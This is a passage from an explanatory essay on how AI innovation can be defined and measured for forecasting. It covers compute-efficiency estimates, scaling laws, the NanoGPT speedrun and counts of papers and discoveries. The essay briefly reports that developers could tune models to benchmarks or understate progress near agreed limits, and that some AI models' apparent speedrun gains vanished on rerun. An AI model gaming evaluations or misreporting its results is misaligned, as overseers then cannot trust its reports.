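# Defining innovation in AI and measuring it for forecasting

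## Why a forecast of AI progress needs a definition of innovation

Broadly, innovation in artificial intelligence (AI) is any change that makes AI systems better, cheaper or more useful. Forecasters care about the pace of innovation because it affects when AI might gain a new ability and how soon a small laboratory could copy a large one's work. A common way to measure this pace is to estimate how much less computing power developers need each year to train a system of the same ability.

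Published answers differ widely. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, found a 1.57-fold yearly saving when they trained small models with the public methods and datasets of 2019 to 2025. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, or fell 2.8-fold a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, analyzes models from 2023 to 2025 and suggests that the yearly figure might be 60-fold.

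These rates compound, so a thousandfold gain in efficiency takes about 15 years at 1.57-fold a year but about 20 months at 60-fold. Some proposals for regulating AI would have governments monitor every training run above a set amount of computing power. *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that this threshold has to come down as efficiency improves, until the dangerous runs are too small to find. A government might expect that to happen in two years or in fifteen, depending on which rate it uses.

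Part of the spread is statistical noise. Anson Ho collected the published estimates in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) and found error bars running from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. But much of the spread comes from measuring different things. *What's going on with AI progress and trends* (2025) gives two guesses for roughly the same recent years: somewhat below 3-fold if progress means predicting text better, and about 4.5-fold if it means doing useful tasks such as writing software.

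Similar figures can also mislead, because they may measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) discusses three well-known estimates for large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots), all with halving times between six and eight months. Two are for the cost of training a model, and the third is for the cost of running one. Byrnes disclaims any expertise in training LLMs, and some of the essay's other criticisms are open to dispute, but to verify this one a reader needs only to check carefully what each estimate covers.

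### How developers train and run a model

A modern AI model is a large network of simple processing nodes. The strength of each connection between nodes is a number called a weight, and a big model has billions of weights. Developers give the network examples instead of writing rules for it to follow, and a training algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this procedure, which is usually called deep learning.

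A language model's training examples are text, cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the first stage, pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a stretch of text. Pretraining data have changed a lot. Patel and Han's 2019 dataset held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, while their 2025 dataset drew on scrapes of the whole web and used a trained filter to select text that improves models. Developers then refine the model in post-training, using worked examples and reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) treats pretraining as the stage that creates a model's abilities and the later techniques as ways of drawing them out, though it grants that the boundary can blur.

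Running the finished model is called inference. It uses computing power every time somebody asks a question, and more when the model works through long intermediate steps before answering.

Compute is the amount of calculation, counted in arithmetic operations. Researchers estimate pretraining compute with a rule of thumb, C = 6ND, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. By this rule, a model with 1 billion weights that reads 20 billion tokens takes 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰, or 1.2 × 10²⁰, operations. That is twelve times the compute of the largest runs in Patel and Han's experiment, and a tiny fraction of what a leading developer uses.

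### One improvement in three units

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. The loss on each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. A model that always gives the correct token a 50% chance has a loss of 0.69, and one that always gives it a 10% chance has a loss of 2.30. Lower is better, but the loss cannot reach zero across ordinary text because text is not perfectly predictable.

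A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts the loss from the size of the model, its data and its training compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained families of small models and obtained a law that, in terms of compute alone, has this form:

loss = 1.9 + k × C^(−0.093)

The 1.9 is the part that no amount of compute removes, and k is a constant that depends on the units. Suppose some starting amount of compute gives a loss of 2.90. The law then predicts:

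| Compute, relative to the start | Predicted loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.90 |
| 10 | 2.71 |
| 100 | 2.55 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 |

Each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by less than the one before. Halving the removable part of the loss, from 1.0 to 0.5, would take about 1,700 times the compute. The constants also vary between studies. Gundlach and colleagues note that an earlier, much-cited study, which used different text and split it into tokens differently, found an exponent of 0.154.

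Now suppose researchers find a better training method, and a model reaches a loss of 2.71 on the starting amount of compute. Without the method, reaching that loss would have taken ten times as much compute. The improvement can therefore be measured as a tenfold reduction in compute or a 7% reduction in loss.

A benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score models, gives yet another figure. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) fitted the scores of 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a popular multiple-choice test across academic subjects, to their training compute, allowing for release date and developer. Ten times the compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2, which would raise a model's score from 50% to 69%. The two studies used different models, so the comparison is rough, but it shows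 how one improvement can correctly be reported as "tenfold", "7%" or "19 points".

The choice of measure can determine whether AI seems to have progressed at all. In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5. Zvi Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that, by this measure, little changed between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later. Users of the two models would disagree. The gains in those years came almost entirely from post-training and from models that reason before answering, and pretraining loss doesn't measure the effect of either.

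### Invention, innovation and diffusion

Economists and statisticians have long distinguished between invention, innovation and diffusion. An invention is a new idea, method or prototype. It becomes an innovation when somebody puts it to use or makes it available for use. Diffusion is its spread to further users. For example, Google researchers described the transformer, the network design behind most leading models today, in 2017. Developers then began to build on it, and almost the whole field later adopted it. These events happened at different times, so the number of innovations counted in a given year depends on which one a forecaster uses.

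The standard definition is in the *Oslo Manual 2018*, published by the OECD and Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office. The *Oslo Manual* defines an innovation as "a new or improved product or process" that differs significantly from what the same unit had before, where a unit can be a firm, a public body or a household. Potential users must be able to get the product, or the unit must have brought the process into use. The OECD calls this requirement of implementation a defining characteristic that separates innovations from ideas and prototypes.

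An innovation can be secret under the OECD's definition. Suppose a company's researchers discover that feeding a model its training text in a particular order cuts the compute for a run by a third, and they tell no one outside the company. While the trick exists only in their notes, it is an invention. Pilot runs count as innovation activity. Once the company uses the trick in its regular training runs, it is a business process innovation, because the OECD requires use in the firm's operations but doesn't require publication. The trick also doesn't have to succeed commercially or benefit society.

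If a rival hires one of the researchers and adopts the trick, the rival has also made an innovation, since the definition covers methods that other firms developed first. A subsidiary that adopts it from its parent company counts too, but another division of the same firm does not. One idea can therefore yield several innovations, and the number depends partly on whether the adopters are separate legal entities.

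The word "significantly" is harder to apply. The OECD concedes that the boundary is unavoidably subjective because it depends on each firm's circumstances, and it allows a series of small improvements to count as an innovation if together they make a significant difference. Much AI progress seems to come through such small improvements. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written (quoted by Byrnes) that leading companies regularly find improvements equivalent to having about 1.2 times as much compute, sometimes 2 times and occasionally 10 times. Ten 1.2-fold improvements multiply to about 6-fold, and under the Oslo definition a company could justifiably report them as ten innovations or as one.

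The private trick therefore qualifies as an innovation, which seems right because it makes models cheaper whether or not anyone hears of it. But outsiders cannot count it. There is indirect evidence that such tricks matter. Among smaller models, Mertens and colleagues found some developers up to 61 times as efficient with compute as others. They inferred this advantage from the performance that compute and release date left unexplained, without observing any secret technique. The gap could also reflect better data, or larger models that helped to teach the smaller ones.

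### What to count

A definition for forecasting also has to draw two other distinctions. The first is between innovation in AI and innovation made by AI. When a model proves a new theorem, it adds a result to mathematics, but the model itself hasn't changed. The proof counts as innovation in AI only indirectly, as evidence of what the model can do.

Innovation in AI and innovation by AI overlap when AI systems work on AI itself. METR, which evaluates AI models, gave six of them a task from a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* (2026) reports that the best two sped up an already well-tuned method by about 1% and 1.5%. Those are small innovations in AI even though AI produced them, because the sensible test is what changed, not who or what changed it.

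The other boundary is between inputs and outputs. Money, staff and compute are inputs to research and are fairly easy to count. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts annual growth at about 1.5-fold for compute per dollar, about 2.5-fold for spending on hardware, and about 4-fold for compute in the largest training runs. None of this growth is innovation in how developers train models. A company that bought four times the chips and repeated last year's methods would still contribute fully to the growth in training compute. Working hours are no better as a proxy for innovation. Two leading contributors to the speed contest told METR that they spent most of their time on ideas that failed.

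Forecasters want to measure outputs, but these are harder to observe. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) explains that researchers usually estimate progress in algorithms as a remainder, the rise in capability that extra training compute does not account for. Economists estimate productivity in the same way, as the growth in output that labour and capital leave unexplained. Both remainders include any error in measuring the inputs. For example, an analyst who underestimates a model's training compute will mistake the effect of the missing compute for progress in algorithms.

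There are four main candidates for the output to count:

- Separate discoveries: new methods, papers or record results, which the forecaster tallies.
- Efficiency: a fall in the compute that developers need to reach a fixed level of performance.
- Capability: a rise in what the best available model can do.
- Useful work or economic value: the tasks that AI completes for people, and what those tasks are worth.

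Capability and efficiency need not rise together. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* (2020) described a two-step pattern in some lines of AI research, in which a new capability first requires a great deal of compute and later versions require less. Capability jumps in the first step while efficiency stays flat, and the reverse happens in the second.

### What a forecast asks of a definition

A forecast needs a unit. In an older interview with Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), Jack Clark asked readers to imagine that carmakers had never agreed on horsepower, so that one advertised 100,000 "foxpower" and another 700,000 "flypower". AI still partly has this problem. Loss depends on the text that a developer tests on, and Tadepalli (2026) writes in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that the overall level of AI technology has no natural units, so only ratios between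 growth rates can be determined. When a quantity grows by a yearly factor, rates are easier to compare using the natural logarithm of that factor, in log points per year. Patel and Han's 1.57-fold yearly growth is 0.45 log points per year and MIRI's 60-fold is 4.09, about nine times as fast.

A rate also needs a baseline period. The three figures at the start of this section cover 2012 to 2023, 2019 to 2025 and 2023 to 2025, and some of the difference between them may be a real change of pace. The rate also depends on the comparison model. Gundlach and colleagues show that the same series of models can have rapid efficiency growth when measured against an old design and none when measured against a recent one.

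Outsiders need access to the data to check a forecast. Estimating efficiency from existing models requires each model's training compute, ability score and release date, but developers often don't disclose the compute. Ho found that, with so few data points, a single trend line could imply efficiency gains of 30,000-fold a year. OpenAI's disclosure of its loss figures is welcome, but they measure how well models predict the company's internal code, which no one else can use for testing.

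The right measure also depends on the outcome that the forecaster cares about. Efficiency is close to what the regulator with a compute threshold needs, but far from what someone forecasting jobs needs, and even a capability score may be the wrong measure for jobs. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page showed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on an index that combines many benchmarks, 166 to 164, but behind it on software engineering, 164 to 167. The gap between test results and workplace performance is probably larger than the gap between tests. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), compared benchmark trends with data on the use of AI inside OpenAI and Google, and concluded that models manage far shorter tasks in real research than the trends imply. That evidence comes from only two companies, but it fits the wider "evaluation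 gap" that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes, in which pre-release test results do not reliably predict usefulness after release.

Finally, a measure should be hard to game. Developers can tune a model to the popular benchmarks without making it much better at anything else, which would make progress look faster than it is. Ho thinks this calls for only a slight discount, because some of the gains carry over to other work, but has no precise figure. Developers could also have an incentive to understate progress. OpenAI proposes that developers agree on limits, based partly on pretraining loss, that none of them will cross until they can better understand and monitor their models. A company near such a limit would have a reason to report a higher loss than the true one, and outsiders would struggle to notice as long as each developer tests on its own private text.

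## Innovation as separate discoveries: counting papers, records and results

The simplest way to measure innovation in AI is to count innovations as separate events. A forecaster might count new training methods, papers, patents or contest records, and then ask whether there will be more next year.

Counting innovations requires a rule for where one ends and another begins, a rule for what is new, and a weight for importance. Without the weight, a change that halves the cost of training counts the same as one that saves 0.1%.

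### Hard cases for the rules

Most people would put the transformer near the top of a list of AI innovations, but it is hard to say how many innovations it was. In 2017, Google researchers described a design that dropped recurrence, in which a network reads text one token at a time, and relied on attention, which lets the network draw directly on other parts of the text. Attention dated from 2014, and other researchers had already published the design's shortcut connections between layers and its way of normalizing signals. The Google team's own additions included running several attention operations side by side.

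In *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, Hans Gundlach treats the switch from recurrent networks to transformers as one change, which is reasonable for measuring its total effect. For counting, a more repeatable rule might be to define one innovation as the smallest change that a developer could adopt separately and that has a measurable effect. By that rule, the transformer was several innovations, some of them older than 2017.

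Chinchilla, a model that DeepMind announced in 2022, is hard to classify under the rule about novelty. It had 70 billion weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion weights but was trained on only 300 billion tokens, although the 6ND rule puts their training compute within about 20% of each other. Chinchilla's network design was not new. DeepMind had discovered that developers were building models too large for the amount of text they used, partly because OpenAI researchers had advised in 2020 that most extra compute should go into size. A count of new methods would miss this discovery, while a count of findings would include it but probably also include the 2020 advice, and so count an error and its correction as two discoveries.

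Programmers knew how to remove duplicate text long before language models existed. In 2021 a team of mostly Google researchers reported that language models trained on deduplicated text reproduced memorized passages about ten times less often and needed fewer training steps to reach the same accuracy. Deduplicating training data counts as at most one innovation if an innovation must be new to the world, but under the *Oslo Manual*, which only requires it to be new to the firm, it counts again each time another developer adopts it. The benefit also varies, since removing duplicates helps more when a dataset has many of them.

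All of these answers are defensible, but a forecaster who switches between them partway through a series will find trends that aren't there.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, avoids some of this trouble by fixing the task. Contestants train a language model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 from 2019 (124 million weights) on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The record goes to whoever reaches a loss of 3.28 on a fixed sample of web text fastest. The rules, which Ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT* reproduces, forbid changes to the data and require enough repeat runs to make a lucky result unlikely (p < 0.01). Contestants publish their code, so outsiders can list the ideas and estimate the size of each one's effect.

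*Evidence on AI R&D Progress from NanoGPT* (METR, 2026) examines the 77 records that 36 contributors had set by March 2026. Training time had fallen from 45 minutes in May 2024 to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup.

Even here, records do not match ideas one to one. Record 20 combined five changes and credits six people. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* divides the progress made during a stretch of 2025 into 16 changes, each saving roughly half a second to four seconds. Contributors spread these changes over 14 code submissions. They built up one change, a dynamic attention window, over four submissions, one of which also contained parts of two other changes.

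The contest's boundaries are also partly arbitrary. When the organizers tightened the timing rules in early 2025, record 21's time rose by about four seconds, which is more than many later records saved. They also excluded a faster run because it split the text into tokens differently. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* describes a similar problem in the company's own contest, where some valid entries blurred the line between improving a model and improving the way it is tested.

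With help from the AI tool Claude Code, METR sorted the records by how non-obvious each idea was and where it came from. Speedups multiply, so the 31-fold total is the product of the speedups from each category. Techniques that contestants imported directly from papers or software libraries account for 6.7-fold, adaptations of existing work for 3.0-fold, and ideas invented in the contest for only 1.6-fold. Shallow and moderate changes together account for about 21-fold, and deeper changes for roughly 1.5-fold.

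Two records show how much the ranking of innovations depends on how they are weighted. Record 3 introduced Muon, an optimizer (the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training), and cut the time by 21%. Record 12 mainly switched to FlexAttention, a newly released software tool that others had developed, and cut the time by 30%. Weighted by time saved, Record 12 is the bigger innovation. METR rates Muon a breakthrough and puts the switch to FlexAttention among the shallower contributions, because Muon was original research that developers later used in far larger models, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

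Weighting records by later adoption puts recent ones at a disadvantage, because it can take a year or more to see whether an idea will spread. A count of breakthroughs would therefore seem to fall in recent years even if the true rate were constant.

The origin of an idea can also be less clear than its label suggests. METR classes Muon as invented in the speedrun. But according to the contest's own history, a central step came from Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse, who had shared a draft paper with the organizers, and several practical choices came from an earlier speed contest in image recognition.

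### What the speedrun can show about AI agents

Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent alongside a person. METR rates all four ideas as shallow to moderate, but thinks four cases are too few to show that agents' ideas are shallower than people's. One agent discovered that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months. Whether fixing a bug is an innovation depends on the rule used for counting.

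METR gives four cautions about reading such a record:

- **Contamination.** A model may have met the relevant ideas in its training data. Starting an agent from the latest record prevents direct copying of earlier entries, but not the reuse of ideas from published papers.
- **Survivorship.** The record contains only ideas that worked. Three Yale students describe in *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026) how they went through dozens of failed experiments to save 0.6 seconds.
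- **Scale.** A trick that helps a model with 124 million weights may do nothing for one with 100 billion.
- **Composability.** Pretraining is only one part of AI research and development, and it is an open question how a speedup there combines with progress in the rest.

The evidence is mixed on whether the gains hold in larger models. The organizers enlarged an October 2024 version of the speedrun model to 1.5 billion weights and matched the largest GPT-2 on a test of common-sense reasoning for $233, compared with $576 for an earlier replication. But they expect some of the tricks not to scale, and Gundlach finds slightly larger gains in the smaller models.

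Survivorship is probably the most serious problem for a count of agents' discoveries. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports about 10,000 runs on a separate track of the contest, where contestants try to minimize training steps and can change little besides the optimizer. The agents set several records and beat the human record, but they improved the best result by only 2%, from 2,990 steps to 2,930, and their lead didn't last. In Prime Intellect's later comparison, the human record was 2,600 steps, while the best model, Claude Fable 5, reached 2,726.

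The agents' speedups of 1% and 1.5% mentioned earlier come from a test on this contest that METR (2026) published in July. The test also shows how much counts of the same work can differ. Starting from record 78, GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants of the training program. METR picked out five main changes, and the contest's maintainer would have accepted four of them. An analyst could therefore report about 650 variants, five main changes, four acceptable changes or a 1% speedup. Two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, appeared to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR reran their programs. The maintainer liked some of the newer models' ideas but described the changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs".

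### More breakthroughs, less improvement

If later discoveries are smaller, the number of breakthroughs can rise while progress slows. Take an invented series in which every breakthrough cuts the compute for some fixed task:

| Year | Breakthroughs | Saving from each | Combined saving | Log points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3.00-fold | 9.0-fold | 2.20 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.50-fold | 5.1-fold | 1.62 |
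| 3 | 8 | 1.15-fold | 3.1-fold | 1.12 |

The number of breakthroughs doubles every year, but the yearly improvement falls by about half over the period. Measured in log points, that improvement is the number of breakthroughs multiplied by their average size. When the number doubles, progress speeds up only if the average size falls by less than half, and here it falls by almost two-thirds each year.

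The speedrun followed a similar pattern. From May 2024 to mid-January 2025, contestants beat the record 19 times, or about 2.5 times a month, and made training 15 times as fast. Over roughly the next 14 months they set 57 more records, about four a month, but made training only about twice as fast again. The share of records that were inventions original to the contest also rose, from one of the first 20 to a third of the later ones. Counts of records or inventions would therefore show acceleration in a period when improvement in training speed slowed sharply.

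METR's explanation is that the early contestants were catching up with known methods. In the July study, it estimated that an invented change takes about eight times as much effort per 1% of speedup as an imported one, but an AI judge estimated the hours of effort from the code, and they are very uncertain. No record in the later period gained more than 8%.

Matrix multiplication is a longer example from mathematics. The work needed to multiply two large n × n matrices grows as n raised to some power, and mathematicians have spent decades lowering the proven upper bound on that power. Between 1969 and 1990 they lowered it from 2.8074 to 2.3755. Six improvements after 2010 lowered it by another 0.0024 in total.

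### Discoveries made with AI

That matrix series comes from *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* (August 2026), written by Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush for METR. It is the broadest attempt to count recent discoveries, and it looks for a change in slope around January 2026 in public data on cybersecurity, mathematics and optimization. AI agents gathered and analyzed the data, and METR expects that some mistakes remain.

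Most of these series track discoveries in other fields, some made with AI, rather than innovation in AI itself. They are useful here because they show how hard counting is even where the records are good.

The clearest rise is in cybersecurity, where the unit is a reported vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker might exploit:

| Software | Vulnerabilities in all of 2025 | In 2026, up to the date shown |
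|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 (June 24) |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 (August 5) |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 (August 4) |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 (August 11) |

Weighting vulnerabilities by severity or exploitation makes the rise smaller. METR finds that the more severe categories have generally grown less. The security firm VulnCheck reported that the number of vulnerabilities rose 45% in the first half of 2026 from the previous six months, while the number known to have been exploited rose only 10%. Attacks can come months or years after disclosure, so the gap may narrow. It is also hard to say how much of the rise AI caused. Reports with some sign of AI involvement make up 42% of the 2026 total for cURL but about 1% for Microsoft, and people who use AI don't always mention it.

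In optimization, METR found no clear acceleration in any of seven series. They include the speedrun, a similar contest in image recognition, the matrix bound, and the rating of the chess program Stockfish, which has risen by around 50 points a year from better software since 2013. METR calls this a puzzle because researchers had announced many striking AI results in optimization.

Mathematics falls in between. METR thinks discovery there has probably accelerated, but that the evidence is weak. The number of papers has certainly grown, with new combinatorics papers on the preprint site arXiv rising from 377 in January 2026 to 743 in July. But papers vary in how much new mathematics they contain, so METR checked five established lists of open problems and found three problems solved with AI between January and August 2026. One was the Jacobian conjecture, to which Levent Alpöge and Claude Fable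 found a counterexample. Another was a problem on Ben Green's list of 100, of which only half was solved.

Lists like these are too short to reveal a trend, and the problems on them differ enormously in importance. The lists also overlap. The Riemann hypothesis is on Hilbert's list, Smale's list and the Millennium Prize list, so adding up solved problems across the lists would count a proof of it three times.

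The list of problems posed by Paul Erdős is much longer, but nobody has reliable dates for the solutions. METR used the publication year of the paper cited for each solution, although Thomas Bloom, who maintains the list, warns against reading the list as a history of when the problems were solved. The resulting series rises in 2026, when many AI solutions appeared, but it also rises in 2024, for which METR has no good explanation.

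### Papers, patents and citations

Papers are the most common unit for counting research because large databases list them with their dates. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) examines whether language models have made researchers more productive, using arXiv's records for the past 20 years, the full text of about 70,000 papers, and about 380,000 titles and abstracts from 2015 to 2025.

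The number of papers in arXiv's AI category more than quadrupled in recent years, while growth in the other large categories sped up only slightly, if at all. Much of the new work was about language models, which more than 40% of the sampled computer science papers mentioned. Established authors had their names on more papers per year than before, but most of the increase disappeared when Brand divided the credit for each paper among its authors, because teams had become larger. Papers in theoretical fields contained no more theorems than before.

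Brand also had GPT-5.4 check 4,800 proofs for errors. The model didn't have to be perfect, because Brand wanted to see whether authors had become more likely to catch the mistakes that an AI model can find. They had not, and if anything the error rate rose in 2025. Brand acknowledges that gains could be hidden in private laboratories or unfinished long projects, and doesn't trust AI judges to rate the quality of results. The study appeared in June 2026 and some of its samples stop at 2025, so it could easily have missed a surge like the one METR found in combinatorics.

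The quadrupling is the figure most likely to mislead someone forecasting AI. It shows that many more people write about AI, but a paper that tests an existing chatbot on new questions adds one to the total whether or not it leads to a better model.

Patents add a test of novelty, because an examiner has to agree that the invention is new and not obvious. They also cover some company work that never appears in a paper. But an invention can be patented without ever being used. Companies file for legal and commercial reasons, often in several countries for one invention, and applications typically stay unpublished for 18 months. If rivals could copy a training method without being caught, keeping it secret is usually safer than patenting it, so patents are likely to miss many of the most important AI innovations.

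Analysts can weight papers by citations to account for importance, since a paper that changes the field usually collects more citations than one that nobody uses. But citations accumulate slowly, and researchers also cite surveys, datasets and benchmarks for convenience. Growth in the field also inflates citation counts. If four times as many papers come out each year, a new paper will tend to collect more citations than an equally important older paper did, so an analyst who counts papers with over 1,000 citations may mistake the field's growth for better ideas.

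### The case for counting, and the problem of secrecy

Counting still has an advantage, because it needs no common scale of capability. A forecaster can keep separate series for proofs and training speed, and check whether the slope of each has changed, without deciding how a proof compares with a faster training run. Counts also make good forecasting questions, because everybody can check the answers. For example, will anyone bring the speedrun record under 60 seconds by the end of 2027?

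Much of the important work in AI happens inside companies that don't publish it. METR thinks it quite plausible that AI companies are finding efficiency improvements at an increasing rate without disclosing them. Companies do announce some improvements, as when Google DeepMind said in 2025 that its AlphaEvolve system had sped up one part of Gemini's software by 23% and so cut Gemini's training time by 1%. But outsiders can't tell how many similar results went unannounced. Public contests may not supply the missing data either, since Anthropic deliberately limited how much Claude Fable 5 would help with requests to develop frontier language models.

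Secrecy would matter less if companies always hid the same share of their discoveries, because the public count would be too low but would still grow at the right rate. There is little reason to expect that share to stay constant as competition grows. If companies published half of their discoveries one year and a quarter the next, the true number could double without changing the public count.

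## Innovation as efficiency: the same performance from less computing power

To measure efficiency, a forecaster picks a level of performance, works out how much compute developers needed to reach it at two dates, and divides one amount by the other. This doesn't require a rule for separating one discovery from the next. It also captures techniques that developers keep secret, provided that outsiders can test the resulting model and estimate its training compute.

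OpenAI's *AI and efficiency*, an early example of this approach, measured the compute needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. By 2019, developers could match it with one forty-fourth of the compute, a reduction of about 1.7-fold a year.

### Definitions and a conversion

Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Anson Ho of Epoch AI calls the term a bit of a misnomer, because better training data also contributes to the fall.

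The compute-equivalent gain of a single improvement is the factor by which developers without it would have to increase their compute to get the same benefit. A method that halves the compute needed to reach a given loss has a compute-equivalent gain of 2.

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁴ operations. A year later, the developer trains another with 4 × 10²⁴ operations, using new algorithms that need half as much compute for the same result. The old algorithms would have needed 8 × 10²⁴ operations to produce an equally good model, so effective compute has risen 8-fold. In natural logarithms, the rise is 1.39 from extra compute plus 0.69 from better algorithms, so extra compute accounts for two-thirds of it.

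Researchers often report the halving time, which is how long it takes for the required compute to fall by half. A halving time of h months means 12/h halvings a year, so the required compute falls by a factor of 2^(12/h) each year.

| Halving time (months) | Yearly factor | Log points per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64 | 4.16 |
| 5 | 5.3 | 1.66 |
| 8 | 2.8 | 1.04 |
| 14 | 1.8 | 0.59 |
| 22 | 1.5 | 0.38 |

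When halving times are short, small differences between them have a large effect on the yearly efficiency gain. Shortening the halving time from 3 months to 2 raises the gain from 16-fold to 64-fold, while shortening it from 22 months to 14 raises the gain only from about 1.5-fold to 1.8-fold.

### The estimate for 2012 to 2023

Most later work starts from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which Epoch AI posted as a preprint in March 2024 and presented at a conference that December. The researchers collected results for more than 400 language models on three standard collections of text, two from Wikipedia and one called the Penn Treebank. They knew the test loss, publication date, number of weights and training dataset size for 231 of the models.

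They began with a scaling law that has separate terms for model size and data:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N and D are the numbers of weights and training tokens, as before. E is the part of the loss that neither can remove, and the other letters are constants to fit. The researchers then let size and data grow with the date:

effective N = N × e^(a × t)

effective D = D × e^(b × t)

Here t is the number of years since a reference date. If a is positive, a recent model behaves in the formula like an older model with more weights, and if b is positive, it behaves like one trained on more data. Since compute is 6ND, effective compute grows at a + b log points a year on top of any growth in physical compute.

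The researchers tried about 90 versions of this model. They tested each by leaving out one language model at a time and predicting its loss from the rest. Their preferred version accounted for about 91% of the variation in the left-out losses. It omits E, which they could not estimate precisely from the data, but a version with E gave a similar halving time.

In the conference version, Epoch AI's rounded constants are about −0.01 for a and 1.27 for b. Their sum, 1.25 log points a year, implies a halving time of 6.6 months. This is close to the 6.1 months that the researchers report as the median after refitting the model to many random resamples of the data. Taken literally, the constants imply that almost the whole gain came from using data better. But resamples that gave a higher a tended to give a lower b, so only the sum is reasonably firm.

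The result also depends on how repeated text is counted. Some of the papers describe models trained on the same text 100 times or more, and the main analysis counts that text once. When the researchers counted every pass, the median halving time fell to 3.0 months, a 16-fold efficiency gain a year, with a range from 0.9 to 22 months. They prefer counting the text once, partly because repeating it helps less and less. That is reasonable for predicting loss, but every pass uses compute.

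Another assumption is that all developers have equally good software at any given date. Ho has since called this clearly false. Parker Whitfill, another researcher, argued that the assumption could bias the estimate in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

Pooling several versions of the model gives a halving time of 7.5 months for the compute needed to reach the same performance. Over the nine years from 2014 to 2023, that compounds to a 22,000-fold reduction. Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same period, so effective compute grew about 22-billion-fold. However, the dataset contains no direct example of even a 10,000-fold reduction. Epoch AI warns against concluding that extremely small models can now match large ones, partly because some improvements may help only at large scale.

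The researchers used the same framework to estimate the transformer's compute-equivalent gain. They predicted the loss of a transformer and of an older design with the same size and data, then converted the difference into compute. At 10²⁵ operations the gain was 9.6-fold (90% interval 4.3 to 34.5), or about two years of progress at the average rate. On a translation test, though, OpenAI had found that a transformer matched a design from 2014 with 61 times less compute. A compute-equivalent gain therefore depends on the task and on the older method chosen for comparison.

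Estimates of an efficiency gain may change even when researchers can calculate the gain from published formulas. Epoch AI calculated how much compute developers would save by following Chinchilla's balance of model size and data instead of OpenAI's 2020 advice. The preprint puts the saving between 1.75-fold and 4-fold, depending on model size, and the conference version puts it between 1.25-fold and 1.6-fold.

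### Why the interval changed

The preprint's abstract gives a halving time of about 8 months, with an interval of 5 to 14 months. The abstract of the Epoch AI conference version, nine months later, also gives about 8 months, but with an interval of 2 to 22 months. Most of the widening comes from reporting a different interval, not from weaker evidence.

The preprint's interval came from the preferred version of the model alone, so it left out any doubt about whether that version had the right form. The conference interval pools results from versions with different forms. It is also a 90% interval, whereas the preprint's was a 95% one. A footnote in the conference paper allows a fairer comparison, in months:

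| Method | Preprint median (95% interval) | Conference median (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred version | 8.4 (4.5 to 14.3) | 6.1 (2.4 to 14.8) |
| Pooled versions | 7.8 (1.5 to 17.6) | 7.5 (0.9 to 24.6) |

The remaining differences have two causes. Epoch AI checked its data again and corrected errors, and it changed how it pooled the versions. The preprint combined the ten best-performing pairs of formula and fitting setting, so one formula could appear several times. The conference paper uses each formula once, which lets more of the disagreement between formulas show. (Its main text labels the pooled range of 1.7 to 22.5 months a 95% interval, but the footnote suggests that the abstract's 90% is correct.)

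A halving time of 5 to 14 months is equivalent to a yearly gain of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold, and one of 2 to 22 months to a yearly gain of 1.5-fold to 64-fold. The wider interval contains both Patel and Han's figure of 1.57-fold and MIRI's of 60-fold, although those figures measure different things. Epoch AI is sceptical of the fast end.

The narrower interval is still in use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2-fold to 6-fold a year, which matches the preprint. In October 2026, Tadepalli used the preprint's 8.4-month estimate and its interval as one of four inputs to a baseline rate. The conference version's wider range is better for forecasting, because doubt about the right formula is a large part of the uncertainty.

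### Catch-up progress and frontier progress

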